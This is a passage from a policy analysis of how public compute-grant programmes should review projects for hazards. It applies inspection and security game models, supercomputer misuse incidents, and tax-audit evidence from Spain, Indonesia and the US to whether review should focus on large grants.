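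This arithmetic gives the number of agents, but not how much harm they could do. For that, the relation between attempts and success matters. Suppose an attacker uses agents to look for a way into a computer system, and each attempt has the same small, independent chance of success. With n times as much compute, the attacker's chance of getting in at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance with the smaller amount. If a Gateway grant gives a 1% chance, a grant 140 times as large gives a 76% chance, and risk rises nearly in proportion to size. That corresponds to a risk exponent, β, of about 0.9 between the two grants. If the Gateway grant already gives a 50% chance, the larger one only doubles it, and β is about 0.1.

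The same attack could therefore have a high β while models can barely carry it out and a low β once they can do it reliably. If an attacker has many possible targets, the extra agents could move on to others after the first success, which would keep β higher. Measuring how often open models succeed at such tasks on a fixed budget of GPU-hours would help a programme more than further estimating how unequal its grants are.

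### Whether large users reach new capabilities first

Supporters of reviewing the top tier can accept all of this and still argue that large users provide an early warning. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance that a developer gets from spending an amount i on training as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h is the number of operations the money buys and f_a is the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time. A given level of performance therefore gets cheaper, and more people can reach it. But a given budget also buys better performance, so the largest users move ahead while others catch up with where they used to be. If a dangerous capability requires high performance, it should appear first in models from the largest users. Governments would then have some time to prepare before it spread, and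 Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing those users addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how long it would take for work that now needs the largest UK grant to fit into a Gateway grant. The largest grant is 140 times the size of a Gateway grant. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. At that pace, it would take 5.3 years. The cost of training one image classifier fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 through better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and at that rate it would take 3.7 years. For language models, one company claimed in 2022 to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, which implies 4.3 years.

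Four or five years of warning would be useful. However, these figures are old, two of the three come from image recognition, and progress in language models may have been much faster since. If the compute needed for a task halved every four months, the warning would shrink to 2.4 years.

Published models can shorten the warning period much more. Pilz and colleagues point out that when a developer releases a model's parameters, others get its capabilities without paying for the training, and the developer cannot take them back. After that, others need only enough compute to adapt or run the model. In the experiments above, adaptation took anywhere from less than one GPU-hour to nearly 100,000. The warning period therefore ends when someone releases an open model with the capability. If that happened a year after the capability first appeared, the warning period would last about a year, even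 if another four years passed before a small grant was enough to train the same model from scratch.

The argument is also hard to apply to public grants, because their largest users are small compared with the companies that build the most advanced models, and so are unlikely to be the first to reach a new general capability. Apertus 70B took more than four times as many GPU-hours as the largest UK grant offers. Yet in the tests that *Apertus* reports, it averaged 54 out of 100 on coding and mathematics, behind SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, which scored 59. Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 71. Many of its rivals had extra training by trial and error, which Apertus did not, so the results partly reflect choices about method. They still show that compute is an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models,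 whose makers publish the data and code as well as the parameters, continue to trail other downloadable models.

The argument applies better to specialised scientific models, since companies may have less reason to build them. UKRI lists engineering biology and medical research among AI Open Access's priority fields, so a UK grant could plausibly produce the most capable model of some biological process. Reviewing the largest grants in such fields might well give early warning. The programme could use what it learns to decide what to look for in small applications, as Pilz and colleagues suggest governments do with information from large developers.

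A large grant that produces an open model also creates risk outside the programme. Xu and colleagues let anyone who accepts an acceptable-use policy download Apertus 1.5. Before the release, they tested the model by hand for several dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. If a model were dangerous, people could adapt it on laptops and rented GPUs that no grant programme oversees. The decision to publish is therefore a good point for hazard review, especially for projects with enough compute to train a strong model. The risk from publishing such models is a better reason to review the largest grants than the number of GPU-hours alone.

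### Bitcoin mining on NSF-funded machines

Few recorded cases of misuse involve anything like these dangers. *OIG SAR 50*, a March 2014 report from NSF's inspector general, describes one of the better documented cases. A researcher used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin, which means earning the currency by running calculations. The computing was worth more than $150,000 and produced bitcoin worth between $8,000 and $10,000 at the time.

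The researcher claimed to be testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. Both universities noted that the researcher had connected remotely, in one case through a site in Europe, and may have tried to hide the activity. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers and was suspended by NSF from receiving government awards. The bitcoin later rose so much in value that its auction returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018).

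The inspector general did not say whether the researcher had a grant, or how large it was. The value of the computing, $150,000, suggests that the misuse was not tiny. At an assumed 10 cents per core-hour, that would have bought 1.5 million core-hours, 30 times XSEDE's median grant, or more at a lower price. Closer review of an application would probably not have helped, because an applicant who planned to mine bitcoin would have described a normal research project. Monitoring had a better chance of catching it, since mining programs run for a long time and do not resemble most scientific software.

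### The 2020 intrusions in Europe

SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020) reported that intruders targeted at least a dozen supercomputers in Germany, Britain, Switzerland and Spain in May 2020. They got in with login details stolen from university networks in China and Poland. Data Center Dynamics reported that a European security team found mining software in two of the attacks.

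James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response, gives a fuller account of the attack in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Bath's machine, Balena, was small, with 3,000 processor cores and about 400 users. The intruders seem to have reached it from other computing centres where Bath's researchers also had accounts. They probably entered Britain through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, after attacking machines in Germany. Bath took Balena offline for nine days. Davenport and some colleagues doubted that cryptocurrency mining was the real motive and thought it might have been camouflage. Bath found no evidence either way about whether the intruders had taken anything.

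The intruders used other people's accounts, so grant size was irrelevant to how they got in. No review of applications could have caught the attack, because the applicants were the victims. None of these reports of the attack gives the size of the grants involved, but size may have mattered indirectly. Davenport notes that heavy users and their students tend to have accounts on as many machines as they can, so one stolen login from such a group could give access to several systems. That would be a reason to require stronger login security from the largest projects, which is a different measure from hazard review.

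### What gets recorded

Two incidents cannot show whether small grants are more dangerous than large ones, particularly when the grant sizes are unknown. Even a long list of mining cases would be a poor guide to other kinds of misuse, because the damage from mining is mainly the computing time it wastes. That damage rises in proportion to the amount used, so β is close to 1 almost by definition. Adapting a biological model for a harmful purpose, by contrast, might use only a few euros' worth of computing and still do enormous damage.

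Mining is also more likely to be noticed, because it uses a lot of computing time and administrators investigate when a machine is overloaded or an unfamiliar program runs for days. A project that trained a dangerous model within its approved hours, using the same software as other projects, would give them little reason to look. Inspectors general mainly pursue fraud, waste and abuse of public money, and a project can be dangerous without involving any of these. The absence of recorded catastrophes is some evidence that serious misuse rarely succeeds, but it is little guide to how often people try or come close. Programmes could easily improve the record by noting the grant's size, its subject and how the problem was found whenever they suspend an account.

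The 2018 report also describes a case from ordinary research funding in which merit review missed four forged ethics approvals. A lead researcher had submitted them with four proposals for studies involving people, and NSF funded all four, for more than $2.3 million in total. The researcher's university discovered one of the forgeries in a routine audit and returned that award, which was by far the largest at $1.6 million. Investigators then checked the researcher's other proposals and found three more forgeries. The researcher settled with the government without admitting liability.

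## Models of inspection when applicants can choose their grant size

The researcher who forged ethics approvals did so because the funder required them. Someone who plans to misuse a compute grant may likewise adapt to a programme's hazard review, for instance by requesting slightly less than the amount that triggers it. A team that causes harm by accident has no reason to do this, because it does not know its project is dangerous.

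A programme planning for accidents can treat the risk exponent, β, as a fixed property of the work. For deliberate misuse, β depends partly on the programme's own rules, because close review of large grants gives misusers a reason to choose small ones. Inspection games and security games, two families of game theory models, deal with opponents who adapt in this way. These models were developed mostly for weapons treaties and airports, so applying them to compute grants is an extrapolation. The grant examples in this section are illustrative and use invented numbers.

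### Inspection games

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) presents an early inspection game in which the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Unlike ordinary sampling theory, it allows for a violator who tampers with the items to make detection less likely. An applicant who splits a large project into several small grants is tampering in this way, by changing the list from which a programme picks grants to review.

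In Dresher's game, the violator could act only once. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the game to a series of violations whose main reward may come at the end, as when someone diverts nuclear material a little at a time until there is enough for a bomb. The inspector has m inspections to spread over n dates, and the violator can commit one violation on each date. An inspection on the same date as a violation always catches the violator and ends the game. The violator sees each inspection, but the inspector does not learn what happened on dates without one.

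Suppose the violator gains only by completing k steps, and that getting caught means failure but no further penalty. Von Stengel's general solution then reduces to a chance of success of

C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

UKRI aims to award Gateway time once a fortnight. If officials secretly picked one of 20 award dates and fully reviewed every application on it, a project that needed one grant would escape review 95% of the time. A project that needed ten grants, awarded on ten different dates, would escape 50% of the time. If officials picked two dates, the figures would be 90% and 24%. But an applicant who could request all ten grants on the same date would still escape 95% of the time when officials picked one date, because only that date would have to escape review. To prevent this, the programme would have to limit each person to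 one application per date.

Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many dates and inspections remain, not on how many steps the violator has already taken. A programme could therefore plan its audits without guessing how far along a hidden scheme is.

Publicly committing to an inspection strategy can also help. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. In the version of von Stengel's game where getting caught leaves the violator worse off than behaving, a violator who faces a committed inspector acts legally while any inspections remain, but nothing deters them after the last one. A programme with a fixed number of audits a year should therefore avoid revealing that it has used them all.

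### Security games and the most attractive option

Security games are about where to put guards rather than when to inspect. In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) model the assignment of US air marshals, who are too few to cover all of the roughly 29,000 daily flights. If the marshals followed a predictable pattern, an attacker could watch them and choose an unprotected flight. In the model, a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first by committing to a checking rate for each target. The attacker, who knows these rates but not where the guards will be on a given day, then attacks the target with the best prospects.

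Extra checks on any other target achieve nothing. The defender should therefore add checks to the most attractive target until it is no better than the second, then add checks to both until they are no better than the third, and so on until there are no guards left. At that point, every target that receives checks offers the attacker the same prospects, x, and the remaining targets are too unattractive to need any. The checking rate for each protected target is

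(gain if unchecked − x) / (gain if unchecked − gain if checked)

For compute grants, the targets are the possible grant sizes. Size affects the checking rate only by changing what a misuser could gain, so a grant ten times as large does not necessarily need to be checked ten times as often.

Programmes also have to deal with many harmless applicants. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Brown, Sinha and colleagues, 2016) models this problem in airport screening, where American officers check about 800 million passengers a year. The attacker chooses which category of passenger to pose as, and everyone else in that category uses up screening capacity. The screener tries to minimise the expected damage from the attacker's best choice.

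Suppose that a programme has 100 large grants and 1,000 small ones, can fully review 100, and always recognises misuse in the grants it reviews. A misuser could do 10 units of harm with a large grant or 8 with a small one. If the programme reviews every large grant, the misuser takes a small one and does 8 units. Under the best policy, the programme reviews about 26 large grants and 74 small ones, picked at random within each group. The expected harm is then 7.4 units whichever size the misuser chooses. Most reviews go to small grants, although each large grant is three and a half times as likely to be reviewed.

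If a small grant allowed only 2 units of harm, the best policy would review about 80 large grants and 20 small ones, for an expected harm of 1.96, compared with 2 if all 100 large grants were reviewed. In both cases, the improvement over reviewing only the large grants is modest, because each review covers only one of a thousand small grants. The model therefore only weakly supports moving full reviews to small grants when there are many of them. It gives a stronger reason to look for a quicker check that can cover them all.

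Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) showed in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that, in a broad class of security games, the best strategy against an attacker who has watched the defender is also a sound response to one who has not. A programme can therefore often plan for misusers who study its review rates before applying, even if it doubts that they do. The result requires that guards who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of it, which is true when each review covers a single application. But it often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and someone who submits ten applications is closer to that case.

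### Splitting one project into ten grants

A misuser may be able to get the same total from several small grants as from one large one. Suppose a harmful project needs 100,000 GPU-hours, in a programme that fully reviews requests above 10,000. A single request for all the hours would have a 20% chance of passing. If nobody checks small requests for hazards, ten separate requests for 10,000 hours would all pass, so the full review would not reduce the project's chances at all.

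Now suppose that each small grant faces an independent 10% chance of detection, and that one detection exposes the whole scheme. The misuser's chance of success by splitting the project is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Even this weak check cuts the chance by almost two-thirds, but splitting is still better than an open request, which succeeds 20% of the time. A stricter full review would not help, because even if it cut the success rate of an open request to 5%, the misuser would still split the project and succeed 35% of the time. To bring the success rate of splitting down to 20%, the programme would need to raise the detection rate for each small grant to about 15%.

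The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The open request has a 20% chance throughout.

| Assumption about the small grants | Chance of obtaining all the hours by splitting |
|---|---|
| No hazard checks | 100% |
| Independent 10% chance of detection for each of ten grants | 35% |
| Same, but each grant can grow by half, so seven are enough | 48% |
| Half of misusers have a cover story that no check sees through, and the others face a 20% chance per grant | 55% |
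| The ten checks all succeed or all fail together | 90% |
| The programme adds up each person's hours and fully reviews the total | 20% |
| The work cannot be split | 0% |

The fourth and fifth rows have the same average detection rate as the second, 10% per grant, but their errors are correlated. If every reviewer asks the same questions, a cover story that satisfies the first will probably satisfy the tenth. Real checks are likely to be correlated to some degree, so 35% is probably too low for a programme whose checks catch one misused grant in ten. Varying the questions or the reviewers would help. Occasionally inspecting the jobs themselves would also help, because a good cover story does not change what the computer runs.

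The calculation also assumes that detecting one of a misuser's applications exposes the others. If the programme rejects only the suspicious application, the misuser can submit another, and needs about eleven applications on average to obtain ten grants. Light checks on small grants therefore do little to prevent splitting unless the programme can find a person's other applications and is willing to stop them.

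If reviewers add up each person's hours across all their grants, a misuser who applies under one name gains nothing by splitting a large request into small ones, and ordinary small grants need no extra checks. A misuser could still evade review by having ten accomplices apply separately, but recruiting them is harder than writing ten applications.

A lower threshold can also help, because it forces a misuser to split a project into more pieces. If each piece has a 10% chance of being detected, a project in 16 pieces has an 18.5% chance of escaping detection, which is worse for the misuser than asking openly. A threshold below about 6,700 GPU-hours would require that many pieces. India's automatic approval below 5,000 GPU-hours would require 21, but without a hazard check on them, the extra pieces don't raise the chance of detection.

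Some harmful projects, like the fine-tuning of biological models described earlier, need only one small grant. Such a project has a 100% chance of getting through without checks and a 90% chance with them. To cut that to 20%, the programme would have to check every small grant as effectively as it does in a full review. Adding up an applicant's hours across grants or slightly lowering the threshold would not reduce the chance.

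Reviewing by size works best for work that cannot be split across grants, since a misuser has to request the full amount in one grant or give up. Model training can usually be split, because training programs routinely save their progress and someone can copy the saved files to another project and continue there. Even a small grant could use many GPUs at once, since 10,000 GPU-hours would run about 400 GPUs for a day if the operator allowed it.

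Time may be a more effective obstacle. If each person had to finish one grant before applying for another, and each grant involved a one-month wait, ten grants would take at least ten months. Someone patient could still misuse the grants, but the programme would have ten months to notice the pattern.

### British rules on repeat applications

The Gateway route has no limit on applications per researcher or per organisation, but each application from the same person must stand alone. Its published rules do not mention adding up a researcher's hours. In AI Open Access, the larger call, a person can lead only one application, but UKRI again sets no limit per organisation. The stricter rule therefore applies to the route where splitting a request is least useful, since a single award can already provide 1.4 million GPU-hours. Both rules probably exist to share scarce computing time fairly, and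 neither page presents them as security measures.

The requirement that each application stand alone gives some protection. Splitting one project into ten applications would break it, so a misuser has to invent ten unrelated projects, each with its own outputs and benefits. This takes less work than it used to, because UKRI allows applicants to use generative AI to prepare applications. An official who reads one application at a time may also be unable to tell that it belongs to a set. The rule would be more effective if the reviewer could see the applicant's other requests alongside the new one.

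Giving priority to people who have not used AIRR before disadvantages repeat applicants but favours a group that applies under ten different names. The application forms ask who will be on each project team, so officials could search for anyone who appears on several projects, not just repeat leaders. They could also compare the descriptions of projects from the same department. Neither check would require more information from honest applicants.

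A simple reform would count all the Gateway hours a project lead has received in the past year, including top-ups, and require fuller review when the total passes a set level. A researcher with several genuine projects would sometimes face an unnecessary review, but that seems acceptable if the review is quick and the level is well above the size of one grant.

### Regulating large numbers of low-risk sites

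Environmental regulators have long had to deal with small risks that add up. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, Black and Baldwin (2012) worked with the four environment agencies of the United Kingdom and Ireland, which concentrate on their most dangerous sites but are also responsible for huge numbers of minor ones. They found that "low risk" in practice means low priority, so the label is as much a decision about where to direct effort as a measurement of danger. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation what's the problem?* adds that choosing which risks come first unavoidably involves political judgements.

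A regulator that assesses each farm separately can miss a serious pollution problem that it would see if it assessed them together. The effluent from any one farm looks trivial, but thousands of farms may be washing out their milking parlours into the same rivers. A compute programme that assesses each grant separately could similarly overlook the combined risk of ten grants to one person, or of a hundred unrelated grants that develop the same hazardous technique.

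Black and Baldwin sort low-risk sites by the kind of risk and by the people responsible for it. A risk may be low by nature or only because of good management, and it may be stable or may grow or accumulate. The people responsible vary in how willing and how able they are to comply. A newcomer who fine-tunes a model without testing its safety is willing but lacks knowledge, so advice may be enough. Advice will not help with a skilled misuser, who is able to comply but unwilling. Black and Baldwin warn that less frequent inspection works badly with people inclined to game the system, and that self-certification is unlikely to succeed with poorly motivated firms.

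The two kinds of applicant may submit identical forms to a compute programme. Black and Baldwin recommend sorting low-risk sites by sector, because assessing each one would cost too much. They would also let field officers depart from the default if they can justify it. Compute programmes could similarly start by sorting projects by subject. A small project on image compression would be low-risk by nature, while one that trains a model on viral genomes might be low-risk only because of the team's precautions, which a reviewer could ask about.

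One example is the inspection of septic tanks in Ireland, which has more than 300,000, mostly owned by households that rarely think about them. At a workshop, regulators ruled out routine visits because there were too many tanks. They preferred to sample the water downstream and look more closely where it was polluted, with some random checks, self-certification, information campaigns and better tank design. A supercomputing centre could do the equivalent of water sampling by searching the records of all jobs for unusual patterns, whatever the size of the grant. This would miss a misuser whose jobs looked ordinary, just as water sampling doesn't identify which tank is leaking.

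### What random audits add

Random inspections take almost no effort to target, and Black and Baldwin consider them fair because the people selected were merely unlucky. If publicized, they can also deter people who are never inspected. In the splitting example, any piece of a project may be audited, so the risk of detection grows with the number of pieces. If a full review catches 80% of misuse, reviewing one small grant in eight at random produces the 10% detection rate assumed above. Nearly one in five would have to be reviewed to make splitting no better for the applicant than an open request. Both figures are optimistic, because one piece of a project probably looks more innocent than the whole.

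Each year, people used roughly 930 small XSEDE grants that the program's board had not reviewed. Auditing one in eight would have added about 116 reviews a year, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a review costs.

The alternative is to give every small grant an eighth of a review. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* addresses this choice for an inspector with two countries to watch. If each extra hour of inspection raises the chance of detection by more than the last, the inspector should pick one country at random and spend all the time there. If each extra hour adds less than the last, the inspector should divide the time between both countries.

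Hazard review probably contains both kinds of work. The first few minutes of searching for a person's other applications, or checking whether a project involves pathogens, may reveal more than the next few, so every grant should get that initial check. Computers can do much of this, which makes it practical even for thousands of grants. Working out whether a training program does what its owner claims might take a day, and stopping after an hour could reveal nothing, so that work is better suited to a random sample.

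Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that compliance declines only slightly faster when inspections are further apart. Those studies are about ordinary businesses, many of which want to comply anyway, so they are probably a better guide to careless researchers than to determined misusers.

### How many applicants are strategic

One reasonable objection to all these models is that hardly any applicants resemble the opponent in them. Most researchers want to finish their work, and many haven't read the review criteria closely enough to exploit them. Their universities also vouch for them. A Gateway project lead needs a contract that outlasts the project, and an academic project lead in the larger call must be at least a lecturer or equivalent. In the screening model of Brown and colleagues, some attackers can pose only as certain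 kinds of passenger. Employment rules limit misusers in a similar way, because becoming a lecturer takes years and anyone caught abusing the position would lose it.

This protection is weaker on the Gateway route, which is also open to firms, because nobody outside a firm vouches for its staff. A small firm that wants compute for a feasibility study has to show that computing time makes up no more than 70% of the project's costs, and fund the rest. For a €20,000 grant, that means about €8,600 of other spending, which makes it more expensive to apply through a fake company.

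A university's support confirms that an applicant works there, but not what they will run. The Environment Agency in England also relies on outside parties, but gets more information from them. Companies that already check pig and poultry farms for supermarkets inspect them once a year and send the agency the results, so it has cut its own visits from two a year to one every three years. Farm size is not a criterion for joining this scheme, because a large farm may be well managed. Black and Baldwin suggest that regulators who rely on others to monitor should also randomly check both the sites and the monitors. A compute programme could ask universities how they check projects, then audit a few of their answers.

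The importance of strategic applicants depends on their share of the expected harm, which could be far greater than their share of applications. Suppose accidents account for 90% of the harm, β for accidents is 0.5, and every deliberate misuser avoids review by asking for small grants. In the lognormal model, reviewing the largest 5% of grants covers 30% of the accidental harm and none of the deliberate harm, or 27% of the total. If accidents account for only half of the harm, the share of total harm covered falls to 15%. Programme staff can therefore largely ignore strategic applicants only if they worry mainly about honest mistakes rather than rare, deliberate catastrophes.

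Honest applicants may also ask for smaller grants to avoid paperwork, and evidence from tax suggests how often people respond to thresholds this way. If many do, a cluster of requests just below the threshold is a weak sign of bad intentions, and an applicant who plans misuse is harder to notice.

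## Evidence from tax and other fields that inspect by size

Tax authorities have long watched large taxpayers more closely than small ones, and economists have measured how people behave above and below the size threshold. Nobody seems to have measured this for compute grants.

### Spanish firms just below €6 million

In 1995 Spain set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found that firms kept their reported revenue just below €6 million to avoid the unit. The figures below come from their longer working paper (2015).

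Firms on both sides of the line faced the same tax rates, kept the same records and went through the same automatic cross-checks against reports from banks and trading partners. Above the line, the authority had more auditors per firm, and they were more experienced, so the line worked much like a review threshold. The unit's firms were only 2% of those that filed a corporate tax return, but they reported about 80% of all taxable profits.

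The study used accounts from 285,570 firms with revenues between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. To measure bunching, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez counted the firms in narrow bands of revenue. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around €6 million, to estimate how many firms those bands would have held without the threshold. The real counts were higher than the curve just below the threshold and lower just above it. They extended the excluded range upwards until the extra firms below the threshold roughly equalled the missing firms above it, assuming that firms had moved rather than closed. The final range ran from €5.7 million to about €6.5 million.

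The average response is then

(extra firms below the line) / (firms expected per euro of revenue near the line)

which came to €94,000, or 1.6% of revenue. This average includes firms that did not respond at all. Almost any firm with a revenue between €6.0 million and €6.1 million could have escaped the unit by reporting slightly less, yet many stayed. After adjusting for them, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that the firms that did respond cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000. Comparing €94,000 with €276,000 implies that only about a third of the firms just above the line moved below it.

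### Lower reporting or lower production

A firm can get below a revenue threshold by selling less or by hiding some of its sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez distinguished the two by measuring firms' spending on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue.

If firms just below the line had really cut production, they would have been unusually productive for their size and needed less of both inputs, so materials and wages as shares of reported revenue would both jump at the line. If they had only hidden sales, their real spending would have been large relative to their reported revenue, and both shares would drop at the line. If they had also overstated their materials and understated their wages, which saves further tax, the materials share would drop and the wage share would rise.

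The data fit the last pattern. Materials fell from almost 80% of revenue to 78% at the line, while wages rose from 10% to 11%. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez use this to rule out explanations, not to prove cause, because the firms below the line had partly chosen to be there.

Firms below the line also reported taxable profits of about 5% of revenue, compared with 6% above it. The gap persisted well away from €6 million, where few firms had reason to adjust their revenue. Lighter monitoring therefore seems to have allowed more evasion among smaller firms in general. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that Spain would gain substantially from extending close monitoring to smaller firms.

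Bunching below the threshold was about twice as strong in industries such as metal manufacturing as in shops and restaurants. Firms in those industries sell mostly to other businesses, which leaves a paper trail, so extra auditors are more of a threat to them than to a restaurant that takes cash. If applicants do not cluster below a compute programme's threshold, it could therefore mean that they are honest, or that dishonest applicants do not expect the full review to catch them.

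The Spanish authority also never raised its threshold. As prices and the economy grew, the number of firms in the unit tripled from 11,107 to 34,923, while its staff stayed about the same size. Compute grants are growing much faster than Spanish firms did, so if a programme keeps its threshold fixed, its full reviews could become less thorough each year without anyone intending it.

### Looking for bunching in grant records

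If applicants behaved like the Spanish firms, honest applicants who trimmed their requests to avoid paperwork would barely affect a review of the largest grants. The upper estimate of how far the Spanish firms moved is 8.7%, and in the lognormal model of XSEDE, about 50 of the 662 grants in the top 5% were within that distance of the threshold. If a third of those applicants had trimmed their requests, reviewers would have missed about 17 grants over five and a half years, and those grants held roughly 0.4% of the compute.

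Applicants for computing time could respond much more strongly than the Spanish firms did, because trimming a request is easier than hiding sales. A firm that hides revenue may have to keep a second set of accounts or turn away customers who pay by card. An applicant only has to enter a smaller number, and loses little if the programme allows top-ups or a second application. The Spanish estimate is also an average for ordinary firms, and a few determined misusers could cut their requests by much more than that average.

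India's scheme is well suited to testing this because it has a 5,000 GPU-hour threshold and a public ledger, but it has far too few projects to fit a reliable curve. People also tend to request round numbers, so a researcher would have to compare any cluster just below 5,000 with those at other round numbers. The British routes are even less suitable, because no single initial award can fall between 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours.

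For compute grants, usage records could take the place of the Spanish data on materials and wages. A team that had disguised a larger project would be more likely than one that had planned a smaller project to ask for a top-up, overrun its grant or continue the same work under a colleague's name. Programmes already hold these records and could use them to compare grants just below the threshold with somewhat smaller ones.

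### Closer supervision of Indonesian firms

Indonesia moved a whole tier of firms to closer supervision without announcing a threshold. Basri, Felix and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Administration versus Tax Rates*, studied 13 tax regions that opened special offices in 2007 for their larger corporate taxpayers. About 330 firms per region, or 4%, moved to the new offices. Each auditor and account representative there handled 17 to 26 firms, compared with 56 to 125 firms, plus individual taxpayers, in an ordinary office. The country's 200 largest firms already had a separate office in Jakarta, so the reform extended close supervision to the tier below.

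Firms that moved were larger than those that stayed, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Basri and colleagues weighted the firms that stayed so that the two groups matched on region, revenue and tax paid in 2005. They then compared how the groups changed between 2003 and 2011. Before the reform, the groups had changed in similar ways.

On average, the 4,183 firms assigned to the new offices paid 127% more tax than they otherwise would have. The effect was 64% in 2007 and kept growing, even though staffing stayed about the same. The government gained a net 64 rupiah for each rupiah it spent on the extra supervision. Reported revenue and costs rose together, which suggests that firms had begun to declare business they had previously hidden.

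Basri and colleagues found no bunching, before or after the reform. Officials had used a formula based on past revenue and tax payments but had not published it, so firms had no clear line to stay below. The same data show bunching below a published revenue line of 50 billion rupiah, above which a higher tax rate applied from 2009. One line determined supervision and the other tax rates, so publicity was not the only difference, but the contrast suggests that Indonesian firms responded when they knew where a line was.

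A compute programme could similarly choose which grants to review for hazards by scoring them on hours, subject, previous use and plans to publish a model. Keeping the weights private would make it harder to design a request that narrowly avoids review. But public funders usually have to explain how they treat applicants, and a secret formula would also make mistakes harder to challenge. Publishing the factors but not the weights might be a reasonable compromise. The Indonesian formula also relied on several years of records, which newcomers to a compute programme do not have.

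In the ordinary offices, staff concentrated on the biggest taxpayers, so a growing firm could expect more attention. With more staff per firm, the new offices spread their attention much more evenly. The link between a firm's size and its chance of an audit weakened by at least 60%, with the exact figure depending on how Basri and colleagues measured size. This may explain part of the growth in tax payments, since reporting more no longer drew as much extra scrutiny.

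The study supports close attention to large cases, but also suggests that authorities can set the size cutoff too high. It does not show what would happen if Indonesia supervised the remaining 96% of firms as closely. A compute programme could not measure a comparable gain, because it would rarely know what harm it had prevented.

### The return on US audits at different incomes

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) compares the return on tax audits of Americans with different incomes, whereas the Indonesian study compares levels of supervision for similar firms. It found that an additional $1 spent auditing people in the top tenth by income yields more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

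An earlier version, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023), sets out the steps behind these figures. It covers in-person audits of individuals for the tax years 2010 to 2014, and uses the tax authority's internal accounts to include management, buildings and other overheads in the cost. The last column of the table adds the extra tax that people pay in the years after an audit. Its figures for the top two groups assume that this later effect is as large, relative to the initial revenue, as it is for everyone else.

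| Income group | Average cost of an audit | Initial revenue per $1, average audit | Initial revenue per $1, additional audit | Revenue per $1 including later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $5,218 | $0.96 | $1.31 | just over $5 |
| Top 1% | $11,382 | $4.25 | $5.82 | about $24 |
| Top 0.1% | $15,170 | $6.29 | $8.62 | $36 |

The $24 is calculated from the paper's figures. Additional audits have a higher return than average ones because some overheads would not grow with the number of audits. Audit rates fell by 40% over the period, which also let Boning and colleagues check whether the authority had already picked the best cases. If it had dropped the least productive audits first, revenue per hour of audit work should have risen, but it stayed about the same. Restoring the lost audits would therefore probably have raised about as much per audit as the existing ones did.

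Boning and colleagues measured the later effect by comparing people whom the authority had randomly selected for audit with similar people who were not audited. Those audited paid more tax for at least 14 years. In present value, the extra payments came to 3.2 times the revenue from the initial audit. The multiple was similar across incomes, although the data were too limited for a precise estimate in the top 1%.

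An average audit of taxpayers in the top 0.1% costs about three times as much as one in the bottom half but initially brings in about 19 times as much money. On these figures, a tax authority with a fixed budget that wanted only revenue would start with the top group.

Counting later payments does not change that order, but it strengthens the case for inspecting people lower down. An average audit in the bottom half loses money on initial revenue alone, but an additional one returns about five times its cost once later payments are included. Small cases were therefore worth inspecting, even though the money found in the average inspection did not cover its cost.

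A hazard review might have lasting effects too. A team that learns to test a fine-tuned model for harmful answers may do so in its next project, whether or not it uses a public grant. But the 14-year effect depends on people filing a tax return every year with an authority that keeps their records. The programme cannot review someone again if they use a three-month grant and never reapply, and a determined misuser may learn from a review only what the reviewers ask.

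The American tax authority also audits by letter, which Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report costs $564, compared with an average of $6,418 for a face-to-face audit. They add that tight budgets probably helped shift work towards letters. Like a light check, an audit by letter usually covers a narrow set of issues. Boning and colleagues leave these audits out of their main estimates, so the figures for the bottom half show only the return on full inspections of small cases.

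### Lost tax and harm from compute

Auditing the largest firms can bring high returns even if most of the loss lies elsewhere. Small firms account for 43% of the UK's tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay, according to official figures cited by Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022). They add that tax authorities nevertheless tend to direct their audits towards large firms. This can make sense, because a loss spread over a huge number of firms takes many audits to find. Similarly, small compute grants could hold a large part of the total risk, and reviewing them could still be a poor use of a reviewer's time.

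A tax authority can compare the two groups because it can add up the money lost to each. Ten firms that each evade £1 million cost the public the same as one firm that evades £10 million, and stopping half of them saves half the money. Harm from compute may not add up this way. Suppose that 100 small projects are all trying to develop the same dangerous method, that each has an independent 5% chance of success, and that the first to succeed publishes it for everyone. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%. If reviewers stop 50 of them, the chance falls only to 92.3%.

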